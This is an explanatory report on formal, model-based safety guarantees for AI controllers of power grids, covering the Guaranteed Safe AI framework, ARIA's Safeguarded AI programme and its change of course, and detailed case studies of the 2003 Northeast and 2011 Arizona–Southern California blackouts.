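# What Infrastructure Failures Show About Safety Guarantees Based on Models

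## Safety guarantees that hold relative to a model

A model-based safety guarantee is a proof that a system will behave acceptably, or a proven limit on the probability that it will not, as long as its surroundings behave as a stated mathematical model allows. Designers of aircraft controllers have used such guarantees for years. In the 2020s, a number of AI researchers proposed extending them to artificial intelligence. Before a powerful AI system acts on some part of the world, a checking program would confirm a proof that its actions are safe, relative to a model of that part of the world. The researchers suggested power grids and telecom networks among the first places for a trial. Operators of these systems already rely heavily on models, and several times those models have left out something important, causing blackouts and outages. Investigators have documented many of these failures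 closely, so the proposal can be judged against them before anyone carries it out at scale.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can find failures but can't show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. What a good test record shows also depends on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that driving conditions stay the same. But other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the assumptions written down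 in a form that a machine can reason from and a regulator can challenge.

### World model, specification, verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's environment responds to its actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks and certifies that the system meets the specification within the world model. For an AI controller that sets the output of power stations, the world model would describe how flows and voltages across the grid respond to each setting. The specification might require that no line ever carries more than its rated current. The verifier would then have to show that the controller's choices never overload a line in the model.

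The paper's appendix gives the formal definition. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that all limits hold, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The definition includes only the policy, model, specification and verifier, not the actual power grid.

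A separate requirement on the model ties the definition to the actual grid. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them. A sound overapproximation allows every behavior the real system can show, and possibly more. If a generator takes between five and eight seconds to respond to a command, a model that allows four to ten seconds is sound, but one that assumes exactly six is not, even if six is the average.

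The guarantee is conditional. Let M be the set of behaviors that the model allows once the controller is running, G the set of acceptable behaviors, and W the set of behaviors that can occur in the real world. The verifier establishes that M lies inside G. The goal is for W to lie inside G, which follows if W lies inside M, but the proof does not establish that it does. When some condition causes behavior outside M, the guarantee no longer applies. Harm need not follow, since the behavior may still lie inside G.

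How hard it is to get W inside M depends on what is being modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0, where there is no explicit model, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. Between these are learned simulators, causal models audited by experts, and, at Level 4, formally verified abstractions of physical law. They expect real systems to mix levels, with strong models of the engineered parts and weaker ones of people. Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate model for open-ended settings. A power grid looks like one of the easier cases, because engineers built it and the physics of circuits is settled.

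### Two kinds of uncertainty

Nobody knows exactly what a grid will do next, so the model has to represent uncertainty, which it can do in two quite different ways. The first is probabilistic, which the paper calls Bayesian. Suppose a wind farm with a capacity of 500 megawatts (MW) is forecast to produce 400 MW at six in the evening, and years of records show that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 MW. Then the chance of output below 300 MW is about 2.3 percent, and a controller can plan around that figure.

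Now suppose the owner has just installed new control software, and nobody knows how the farm will react to a disturbance on the grid. With no records to fit a curve to, the engineers can defend only a range, from 0 to 500 MW, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for every value in it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Computer scientists handle it with nondeterminism, a set of possible behaviors without probabilities.

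The set of distributions in the formal definition lets a guarantee combine probabilities with a worst case. If the engineers trust the bell curve but can only place its standard deviation between 50 and 100 MW, the chance of output below 300 MW is between 2.3 and 16 percent, and a sound guarantee has to use 16. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) sought a similar guarantee that, for every condition in an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most some stated percentage.

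Modeling with ranges is safer than modeling with curves, but it costs more. If the operator assumes the wind farm could produce any amount, including nothing, it must keep 400 MW of other generation ready even on an evening when the farm will almost certainly produce something. At the extreme, if the model allows any number of lines to fail at once, no way of running the grid meets the specification, so somebody has to decide what the model will exclude.

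### How likely is the model to be wrong?

A standard objection to this approach is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, and they work through the simplest case in a footnote. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

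The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on, so it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The proof applies as long as the model is right at every step.

The large number of steps weakens the bound. A grid controller that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps in a year, which gives the following bound.

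| Chance per hour that the model is wrong (ε) | Average gap between wrong hours | Bound for the year, (1 − ε)ⁿ | Weaker bound, 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6 weeks | 0.0002 | none |
| 10⁻⁴ | 14 months | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 104 years | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A model that is wrong for one hour every fourteen months, on average, supports only a 42 percent guarantee of safety over a year. A 99 percent guarantee requires a model that is wrong for no more than about one hour per century.

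The last column gives 1 − nε because (1 − ε)ⁿ is valid only if ε limits the chance of error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε limits only the marginal probability, the chance of error in each hour taken by itself, the hourly probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The chance of at least one error is still no more than their sum, nε, so the chance of no errors is at least 1 − nε. At one error in ten thousand hours, the bound for a year drops from 0.42 to 0.12, and at one in a thousand it guarantees nothing. In practice, model errors probably cluster. A model that omits some kind of storm is wrong for every hour of the storm and fine for the months around it. For a given ε, clustering makes an error-free year more likely than either bound implies, but it also concentrates the errors in hours when the equipment is already under strain.

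In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic, because it counts every error in the model as a breach of the specification. Grid models are always slightly inaccurate, yet grids still supply power. A model should count as wrong only when its error exceeds what its ranges allow for, and engineers can lower ε by widening those ranges. Conservatism means widening what a model allows, or operating further from its limits, to cover error in the model.

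The value of ε has to come from outside the proof, because a proof that assumes the model is correct cannot also measure how often it is wrong. An operator could estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, but the figures in the bottom row are too small to confirm this way in practice. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that errors are as rare as 1.1 in a million hours, the operator would need roughly 300 years without an error and would have to assume that the coming years resemble those. Anyone who claims so small an ε is relying on something else, such as physical argument, generous margins, evidence pooled across many grids or judgment.

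ε can easily be much larger than the probability of harm that the verifier bounds. One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Suppose a verifier proves this for a year of operation, and the model is as reliable as the bottom row of the table. The model then has about a one in a hundred chance of failing during the year, which is a hundred times the limit that the verifier proved. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues would add a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and hands control to a backup system when they disagree.

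### How operators keep a grid secure

Generators on an alternating-current grid have to match customers' demand from moment to moment, and the grid's frequency shows whether they do. Large generators spin in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. A drop of a few percent can damage turbines, so protective devices at power stations disconnect them before that happens, which makes the shortage worse.

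Voltage is more local. Operators try to hold it within roughly five to ten percent of its nominal value at each substation, mostly by adjusting reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors but delivers no net energy. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power nearby and rises when there is too much, causing equipment to disconnect to prevent damage. Lines are also limited by heat, because an overloaded conductor expands and sags toward whatever is beneath it.

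Power flows over every available path, in proportions determined by physics. When a line disconnects, its flow shifts to the remaining lines within a fraction of a second. If one of those lines then overloads and disconnects, its flow shifts too. This is a cascade, a sequence in which each failure overloads or disconnects further elements. Operators can't react quickly enough to stop a cascade, so they set up the grid in advance to prevent one from starting.

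Grid operators plan for contingencies, which are losses of one or more grid elements, such as a line or a generator. The usual standard is the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose that two identical lines feed a city, each able to carry 1,000 MW. Together they could deliver 2,000 MW, but under N-1 they may deliver only 1,000 MW, because either line must be able to take over the whole flow immediately if the other fails. Half the capacity therefore goes unused on an ordinary day. After a loss, operators have a limited time, often half an hour, to rearrange generation so that the grid could withstand another.

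All of this requires knowing how things stand at present, which is less simple than it sounds. Thousands of instruments report every few seconds, with noise, gaps and the occasional plain error. A state estimator, software that infers the grid's present voltages and flows from these incomplete measurements, looks for the state x that fits them best, typically by minimizing

Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

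where zᵢ is a measurement, σᵢ its expected error, and hᵢ(x) the reading that the instrument ought to give if the grid were in state x. The functions hᵢ come from a model of the network: which lines exist, how they connect, which switches are closed. So even the operators' picture of the present is partly a product of the model. Every few minutes another program takes the estimated state, removes one listed element at a time, recomputes the flows and voltages, and flags any loss that would break a limit.

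Reserves and load shedding back up the rule. Reserves are generating capacity that operators hold back, commonly enough to replace the largest single unit that could fail. Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting customers to keep supply and demand in balance. Relays disconnect customers automatically in blocks when the frequency falls below preset values, and operators can also order disconnections by hand, usually as rotating outages. Load shedding is a last resort, but if done in time, it preserves service for the remaining customers.

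This is already assurance relative to a model. The network data, equipment ratings, forecasts and list of contingencies make up the world model. The limits on frequency, voltage and line loading are the specification, and the contingency program serves as the verifier. N-1 is a nondeterministic requirement in the computer science sense, because the limits must hold for every loss on the list, regardless of how likely each one is. The list also determines which events are excluded, usually including the failure of two unrelated lines in the same minute.

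The control room mostly lacks a formal proof. The program simulates a finite list of losses from a single estimated state. Nobody proves that the limits would also hold for other states that fit the measurements about as well, or for the states the grid passes through before the next run. An AI-driven verifier could close those gaps, which would strengthen the step from M to G. It would not change the step from W to M, which would still rely on the same network data and the same ideas about what can go wrong.

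Blackouts can therefore test the newer proposal. When the software correctly computed what the model implied and the grid then behaved differently, a guarantee proved from the same model would have failed too. But investigators write up disasters and not the millions of uneventful hours, so the cases can show which parts of a model go wrong without providing a value for ε. Grid engineers also rarely try to build a sound overapproximation, so the failure of their model is weaker evidence against a more cautious one they might have built.

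### ARIA's plan for grids and telecoms, and its change of course

The most concrete attempt to apply the method to infrastructure was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Advanced AI would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs, which a small, separately verified checker would accept or reject. Dalrymple wanted the programme to demonstrate, in at least one narrow domain, that the AI improved on existing operations in both performance and robustness. His examples included balancing electricity and allocating radio channels in 5G networks.

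In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) invited applications for a first phase that offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, with a little over £8 million to follow for two to four of them. The energy tasks included dispatching power in real time, stabilizing the grid's phase and planning new transmission. The telecoms tasks included allocating radio channels in real time to save energy and managing backhaul, the links that connect masts to the core network. *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate flexible demand and supply at the edge of the grid, where a lack of safety guarantees keeps operators from using teams of learning agents.

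ARIA also required the domain to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", meaning the difficulty should come from the number of parts involved, not from unsolved science or things nobody can measure. Circuit physics easily meets these conditions. It is less clear whether a whole grid does, with all the equipment that plant owners and households have attached to it, and ARIA's task list included keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels.

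In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) still gave July 2026 as the date for choosing the final application areas and the end of 2027 for deployable products or real pilots. It also reserved £18 million for a single organization to develop the machine learning. ARIA abandoned that award shortly before applications closed. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations, so much of what the award was meant to fund would probably be developed anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids and other infrastructure.

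ARIA next dropped the second phase of cyber-physical applications. In a notice on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, it again cited the speed of AI progress, which had disproved its assumption that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. It judged that assured tools were needed most urgently in cybersecurity. Projects from the first phase would run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended.

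In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave two reasons for the overall change. AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore aim to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million moved to tools for modeling and proof, and applications would begin with cybersecurity, although the 2024 call had set verified software aside as something the AI community already believed to be possible and valuable.

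None of these reasons concerns the quality of grid or telecom models, so the cancellation is not evidence that the method fails on infrastructure. It does remove the nearest opportunity to find out. Ammann still lists energy and telecoms for later, as the tools mature. She concedes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes instead to rely on certificates that one AI searches for and a simple program checks. As these methods improve, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit.

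## The 2003 Northeast blackout and a wrong picture of the grid's present state

Any check of a grid's security starts from an estimate of the grid's present state. If the estimate is wrong, the result doesn't apply to the real grid, even if the calculation is correct. On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, two control centers responsible for northern Ohio lost track of which lines were in service. By 16:13 Eastern time, a blackout had cut off 61,800 MW of demand and affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

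Two investigations reconstructed the afternoon's events. Both governments commissioned the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's operating rules, published its own final report in July 2004. The two reports agree on most of the facts but not entirely on what counts as a cause.

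### How a state estimator works

The state x of a grid consists of the voltage at every substation and its phase angle, meaning how far its cycle runs ahead of or behind a reference point. From these and the network's layout, an engineer can calculate every flow. The instruments supply readings z, which relate to the state by

z = h(x) + e

where h(x) is again what the network model predicts and e is the instruments' error. The fitting method described earlier is called weighted least squares. Because h is nonlinear, the program starts from a guess and improves it step by step:

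Δx = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW (z − h(x))

H describes how much each reading would change with each part of the state, and W gives more weight to the more precise instruments. The program stops when the steps become negligible. If the network model is badly wrong, the steps may never become that small, and the program then returns no answer.

When the estimator does return a solution, the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the values the model predicts, offer a check. With m readings and n unknowns, the weighted sum of squared residuals should be around m − n if instrument noise is the only source of error. A much larger sum means that a reading is bad or the model is wrong. Software commonly discards the most suspicious reading and tries again, which works for a broken meter but can throw out good data if the error is in the model.

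A small example shows how much the estimate depends on the list of lines in service. Two identical lines, A and B, carry power from a station to a city. Each line has a meter, the station has a third, and each meter has an expected error of 5 MW. Since the lines are identical, the model has one unknown, the flow f on each, and the best estimate is (A + B + 2 × station) / 6. In the last column, line B has disconnected but the model still lists it as in service.

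| | Both lines in service | Line B out, model unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on A | 303 MW | 603 MW |
| Meter on B | 298 MW | −2 MW |
| Station meter | 602 MW | 602 MW |
| Estimated flow on each line | 301 MW | 301 MW |
| Weighted sum of squares | 0.5 | about 7,300 |

The estimate is the same in both columns, and the problem shows only in the residuals. With two more readings than unknowns, noise alone should push the sum above 6 only one time in twenty, so it can't explain a sum of 7,300. But if only the station has a meter, the estimator finds 301 MW on each line with no mismatch. Residual checks can detect an error only if there are spare measurements close to it.

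Contingency analysis then starts from the estimator's output. In this example it simulates the loss of line A, shifts the whole 602 MW to line B and, if B can carry that much, classifies the city as secure. But line B is already out of service, so losing A would black out the city.

### A regional estimator with missing lines

The utility FirstEnergy operated the grid in northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), had a wider view of the grid and oversaw 37 areas, including FirstEnergy's. American Electric Power (AEP) operated the area to the south, under a different reliability coordinator, PJM.

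MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15, it produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. An analyst traced the mismatch to a line in Indiana that was out of service but that the model still showed as in service, because its status was not yet linked automatically to the estimator. He corrected the status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00 and a contingency analysis by 13:07. But he had switched off the five-minute trigger while troubleshooting, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

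At 13:31, FirstEnergy lost Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland. At 14:02, the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected. According to the Task Force, the loss of this line made no electrical difference to FirstEnergy, but it mattered because the line, too, had no link to MISO's estimator. When staff noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator wasn't running and switched its trigger back on, the estimator could not find a solution. An engineer identified Stuart–Atlanta as the likely reason, but at 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told him that the line was in service, so he spent another twenty minutes trying to fit the measurements to a network model that wrongly included it. A call to PJM at about 15:29 confirmed that the line was out. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both programs were back on automatic at 16:04, two minutes before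 the cascade.

MISO still regarded these tools as under development. FirstEnergy had its own state estimator, which ran every half hour, but its automatic contingency analysis had been causing problems since 1995. Staff were supposed to run the analysis manually when they had doubts about the grid, but the investigators found no sign that anyone consulted it that afternoon.

### The alarms stop at FirstEnergy

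FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn when something changed. The last valid one arrived at 14:14. The alarm program, part of General Electric's XA/21 control software, then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until its buffers overflowed. At 14:41, the server running it failed. The system automatically moved the program, still stalled, to the backup server, which failed thirteen minutes later.

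Both failures triggered pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff assumed the problem was fixed and didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. The software had no alarm for the failure of its own alarms, so the operators couldn't tell a frozen program from a quiet grid. NERC notes that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have come in during the ninety minutes it took the operators to become suspicious.

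Much of the information about the grid's true state was still available at FirstEnergy, whose control system kept collecting largely valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. But FirstEnergy had no wall map showing the state of its lines. To find a lost line, an operator would have had to look through one display after another, on screens that at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three.

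About eight weeks after the blackout, engineers identified the defect as a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular order. The alarm routine had about a million lines of code. OODA Loop (2004) describes a code audit by General Electric and a contractor, and quotes a FirstEnergy spokesman who said the fault had never appeared before the day of the blackout. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarms had failed before, but not in this way. The Register (2004) reported that engineers reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory by inserting delays into the program while feeding it alarms.

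Ordinary testing tends to miss race conditions, because the timing that triggers them is absent from nearly every run. A proof can cover every possible ordering of events, so this bug is an argument for formal verification, at least of software. But a verified alarm program would still have needed correct data and somebody to respond to its alarms.

### Three trees and a series of phone calls

Each of FirstEnergy's first three major line failures came from a tree that had grown too close to the wires. All the lines in the table ran at 345 kilovolts (kV) and were part of the backbone of the local grid.

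| Line | Disconnected at | Flow, share of emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | Tree |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | Tree |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | about 120% | Relay response to overload |

The Star–South Canton line had touched a tree earlier, at 14:27, and reconnected automatically. AEP, which owned the other end of the line, called FirstEnergy five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm and saw no problem. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment at the site and got the same answer. A minute later, AEP's staff dismissed their fault recorder's data as a fluke.

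From 15:35, power stations called to report voltage spikes, and the operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last time to say that the plant was close to shutting down. At 15:36, MISO called about an overload that would follow if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, not knowing that the line had failed four minutes earlier. A tree-trimming crew had seen it fail but reported the wrong line, and when FirstEnergy's operator checked that line, power was flowing on it normally. At 15:42, one operator told the computer staff that nothing on his screens seemed to be updating. At 15:56, when PJM warned that Sammis–Star was overloaded, FirstEnergy still thought that AEP must be the one losing equipment.

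The operators' doubts were understandable. Each caller knew only part of what was happening, and the operators weighed each report against a screen that had usually been right. But the screen wasn't independent evidence. The alarms had stopped working, which was why the screen showed no trouble and why the operators doubted the callers.

With the three backbone lines gone, power shifted onto the smaller 138 kV lines, and sixteen of those failed too. The loss of one at 16:05:55 pushed more power onto Sammis–Star, the last strong path into northern Ohio from the southeast. Two seconds later Sammis–Star disconnected, although no tree had touched it. Its protective relay compared voltage with current and worked as designed, disconnecting the line because low voltage combined with very high current looks much like a distant short circuit. Similar relays then disconnected overloaded lines across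 Ohio and Michigan, and power surged around Lake Erie to reach Detroit and Cleveland. The Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid without enough generation to support itself, and more than 508 generating units shut down.

### What a correct proof would have been worth

Suppose FirstEnergy had used a verifier like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose to certify the grid just before 15:05. The Task Force's simulations are a good substitute for the verifier's answer. The Task Force built a model with more than 43,000 substation connection points and matched it to recorded measurements at over 1,500 places. It then removed more than 800 elements or combinations of elements in turn, and none of the removals broke a limit. The grid met the N-1 criterion, and a certificate to that effect would have been correct.

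One of the cases was the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line. When it failed, the remaining lines stayed within their limits, as the certificate would have guaranteed. But the guarantee covered only one loss. After that, losing either Hanna–Juniper or the Perry plant would have pushed another line above its emergency rating. A new check from the grid's true state would have failed, but one that still modeled Harding–Chamberlin as in service would have kept passing every few minutes, with no error in its mathematics.

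MISO had a tool that did more or less this. It monitored selected groups of lines for overloads, using a shared database of outages that utilities weren't required to update promptly. The database didn't show Harding–Chamberlin as out, so the tool predicted no overload for the loss of Hanna–Juniper. NERC found that the tool would have flagged the danger as early as 15:10 with up-to-date data, 22 minutes before Hanna–Juniper failed. Replacing the tool's calculation with a formal proof would not have helped, because the error was in the data.

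A more careful verifier could require the limits to hold for every state consistent with the evidence, rather than for one estimated state, and treat any line without a confirmed status as possibly out. That would be a sound overapproximation of the grid's present state, but it would have significantly reduced the power the grid was allowed to carry that afternoon. In the two-line example, if either line might already be out, N-1 allows no power to reach the city. A large grid has more paths, so it would lose a smaller share of its capacity, but each unconfirmed line would still reduce it.

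An easier safeguard is to let certificates expire. MISO's estimator showed signs of trouble, first a large mismatch and later a failure to solve, but there was no rule for what to do without a valid picture of the grid. A certificate that expired after ten minutes without a good estimate would have expired well before the first of FirstEnergy's lines failed, though someone would then have needed a safe way to run the grid without it.

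Even a perfect picture of the grid's state might not have prevented the blackout. NERC's rules gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid secure again, but the Hanna–Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line, so an operator could have followed the rule and still been too late. The 30-minute allowance makes sense for unrelated failures, because a second one within half an hour is very unlikely. These failures were related because FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space that its line ratings assumed was clear, which made the ratings false in several places at once. NERC calls this a common-mode failure, which this report calls a common-cause failure. An up-to-date estimate of voltages and flows would not have revealed the problem, because such estimates don't include the height of the trees.

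### Voltage limits that FirstEnergy had not studied

Besides the errors about the state of the grid and the clearance under its lines, the investigators found that FirstEnergy misunderstood how its grid would respond. Better measurements alone could not have corrected that misunderstanding.

Voltage does not fall steadily as demand rises. The simplest version of the problem has a source of voltage E feeding a load P through a line with reactance X, its opposition to alternating current. If the load draws no reactive power, the voltage V at the load satisfies

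V² = (E² + √(E⁴ − 4P²X²)) / 2

As P grows, V falls slowly at first and then faster. When P reaches E²/(2X), the square root is zero and V, in this simple case, is 71 percent of the source voltage, well below any limit an operator would use. For any larger load the equation has no solution, which physically means that the voltage collapses.

Utilities install capacitors to support voltage, but capacitors also raise the voltage at which the grid collapses. In the same example, a capacitor bank large enough to raise the maximum load by about a third raises the collapse voltage from 71 to 93 percent. Voltage readings therefore stay closer to normal as load grows, and operators get much less warning of a collapse. The Cleveland–Akron area depended heavily on capacitors that afternoon.

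FirstEnergy allowed voltage to fall to 90 percent of nominal, while most of its neighbors set the limit at 95. Its predecessors had to disconnect customers in 1994 to avoid a collapse, and they ran the area to stricter limits until about 1998. After more than 10,000 simulations, the Task Force concluded that if the Perry nuclear plant had shut down after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, the critical voltage at one substation, below which the grid would collapse, would have been 92.5 percent. A voltage of 91 percent there would have been acceptable under FirstEnergy's rules, even though the grid would already have been past the point of collapse.

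In May 2003, AEP had also warned FirstEnergy that any of nine pairs of outages would probably cause voltage collapse across northeast Ohio. FirstEnergy's own summer study mostly considered the loss of one component at a time. It assumed that every transmission line would be available and that only one large power plant would be out. On August 14, several generating units were out of service, although demand was about 1,000 megawatts below the peak in the study.

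An estimate of the grid's state can therefore be current even when the model is inadequate. A verifier that knew the exact state but used FirstEnergy's 90 percent limit could have certified a grid on the edge of collapse. It could also have certified a grid that had already lost a line, if it had used a well-studied limit but a state from 15:04. Correcting the limit takes engineering studies before the summer, while keeping the state current takes working data links on the day.

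The investigators disagree about how much the voltage limits mattered. The Task Force lists FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its voltage problems as one of four groups of causes. NERC lists it under other deficiencies, because the lines failed from contact with trees and a voltage collapse did not start the sequence. NERC's classification fits the order of events better. But the unstudied limits still matter for judging a guarantee, because they would have been wrong on many other afternoons when no line touched a tree.

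### NERC's objection to blaming the software or the trees

NERC attributes the blackout to what people and organizations decided, did and failed to do. It rejects explanations that stop at a failed alarm processor or a branch touching a wire, and says that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose." FirstEnergy had no way to detect that its alarms had failed, and it did not keep its lines clear of trees. Its computer staff neither informed the operators nor tested the alarms after the restart. MISO used outdated information to monitor current conditions and had not linked important lines to its estimator. NERC counts something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and it holds that the organizations could have corrected every cause beforehand.

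GE Energy (2004) also objected to accounts that blamed its software, pointing out that operators still had access to accurate information. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the investigators had found the same thing.

Most of the items on NERC's list are failures to keep some part of a model accurate. A line rating assumes a certain clearance beneath the line, which lasts only if someone cuts the trees. A list of lines in service stays accurate only if someone connects each new breaker signal to it. For the early afternoon, the organizational explanation is therefore compatible with the one based on models, because it explains why nobody noticed or fixed the errors that made the security calculation no longer apply to the grid.

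By 15:41, MISO's programs were working again. At 15:48, PJM knew of a possible overload on the Sammis–Star line, but it and MISO had no effective procedure for handling a problem that one saw in the other's area. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of total electrical load, while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076.

Disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron could probably have stopped the cascade. The Task Force puts the amount needed at 1,500 MW at any time before the Sammis–Star line failed, though it also says 15:46 may already have been too late. NERC puts it at 2,000 MW after the loss of the Star–South Canton line. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers and no effective manual plan, and its operators had never trained on a simulator. Better information would have given them more time, but they would still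 have had no effective way to disconnect enough customers.

NERC's objection therefore conflicts with the claim that a better model alone would have prevented the blackout, but not with the narrower claim that a guarantee depends on its model being true. If anything, it adds to the assumptions behind such a guarantee, which must include that people trim trees, connect data and restart programs. An automated controller reading the measurements directly might not have needed the alarms, but it would still have needed correct line statuses and ratings, and authority to disconnect customers.

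### Repairs and mandatory rules

FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace the XA/21 system. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that the company installed General Electric's fixes and brought the replacement forward. ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) quotes an order for FirstEnergy to apply every fix needed for reliable operation until the old system was replaced. MISO finished its estimator and contingency analysis and put them into full operation.

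NERC gave FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM until the end of June 2004 to certify that they had corrected the direct causes. It planned to audit the readiness of every control area and reliability coordinator within three years, collect reports of line outages caused by vegetation, and write its first measurable standard for the distance between trees and wires. It also recommended guidelines for real-time tools in control rooms and better exchange of modeling data.

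The larger problem was that compliance with the reliability rules was voluntary. NERC identified seven violations of its policies in the events of August 14, but it was a voluntary body whose members voted on its rules, and it had no legal power to enforce them. Investigators of earlier blackouts, including those of 1965 and 1996, had found some of the same faults, such as poor tree clearance and operators unable to see the state of the grid. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory by law, with substantial penalties for violations.

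The US Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007. They had been in force for four years when the 2011 Arizona–Southern California blackout began.

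## The 2011 Arizona–Southern California blackout and events outside the modeled area

On the afternoon of September 8, 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step in a switching procedure, and a 500 kV line disconnected. Eleven minutes later, San Diego, northern Baja California and the area around Yuma, Arizona, had no power, and about 2.7 million customers were cut off. The N-1 criterion is meant to ensure that a grid survives the loss of one line, and this line had failed several times before, most recently that July, without causing a cascade.

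FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC investigated the blackout and concluded that the grid had not been N-1 secure before the line failed (FERC and NERC, 2012), even though every major route into the area was carrying less than its limit two minutes before the failure. Much of the information the operators lacked was about other operators' networks, whereas the Ohio operators in 2003 had a wrong picture of their own lines.

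### Where a grid model ends

The western grid runs from Canada to Mexico, and in 2011 it had 53 transmission operators. Each had detailed data on its own area but much less on the others, partly because neighbors regarded some of their data as commercially sensitive. An operator therefore models its own area in detail and replaces the rest of the grid with an equivalent, a much smaller network intended to respond the same way at the boundary between the two.

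The standard method is to eliminate the external voltages from the circuit equations. Let b stand for the boundary substations and e for the external ones. The currents I entering the outside network depend on the voltages V through a matrix Y, which describes its lines:

I_b = Y_bb V_b + Y_be V_e

I_e = Y_eb V_b + Y_ee V_e

Solving the second equation for V_e and substituting the result into the first gives

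I_b − Y_be Y_ee⁻¹ I_e = (Y_bb − Y_be Y_ee⁻¹ Y_eb) V_b

The matrix on the right becomes a few fictitious lines between boundary substations, and the term subtracted on the left becomes fictitious generation or demand at those substations. This equivalent is exact only for one external layout and one set of external currents. A line failure outside the modeled area changes Y_ee, and a power station shutdown there changes I_e. Either change leaves the equivalent out of date until someone recalculates it.

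The Imperial Irrigation District (IID), which supplies the desert east of San Diego, used a cruder model in its contingency program, with a fictitious generator at the far end of each line to a neighbor. IID couldn't use it to predict what would happen when a line deep inside a neighbor's network failed, because the model didn't include those lines.

### Eleven minutes from one line to a blackout

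Power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes. The southern route was a chain of 500 kV lines from Arizona, including the Hassayampa–North Gila line, which Arizona Public Service (APS) operated. The northern route, Path 44, was five 230 kV lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route ran between them, through the lower-voltage networks of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID) and a federal power agency.

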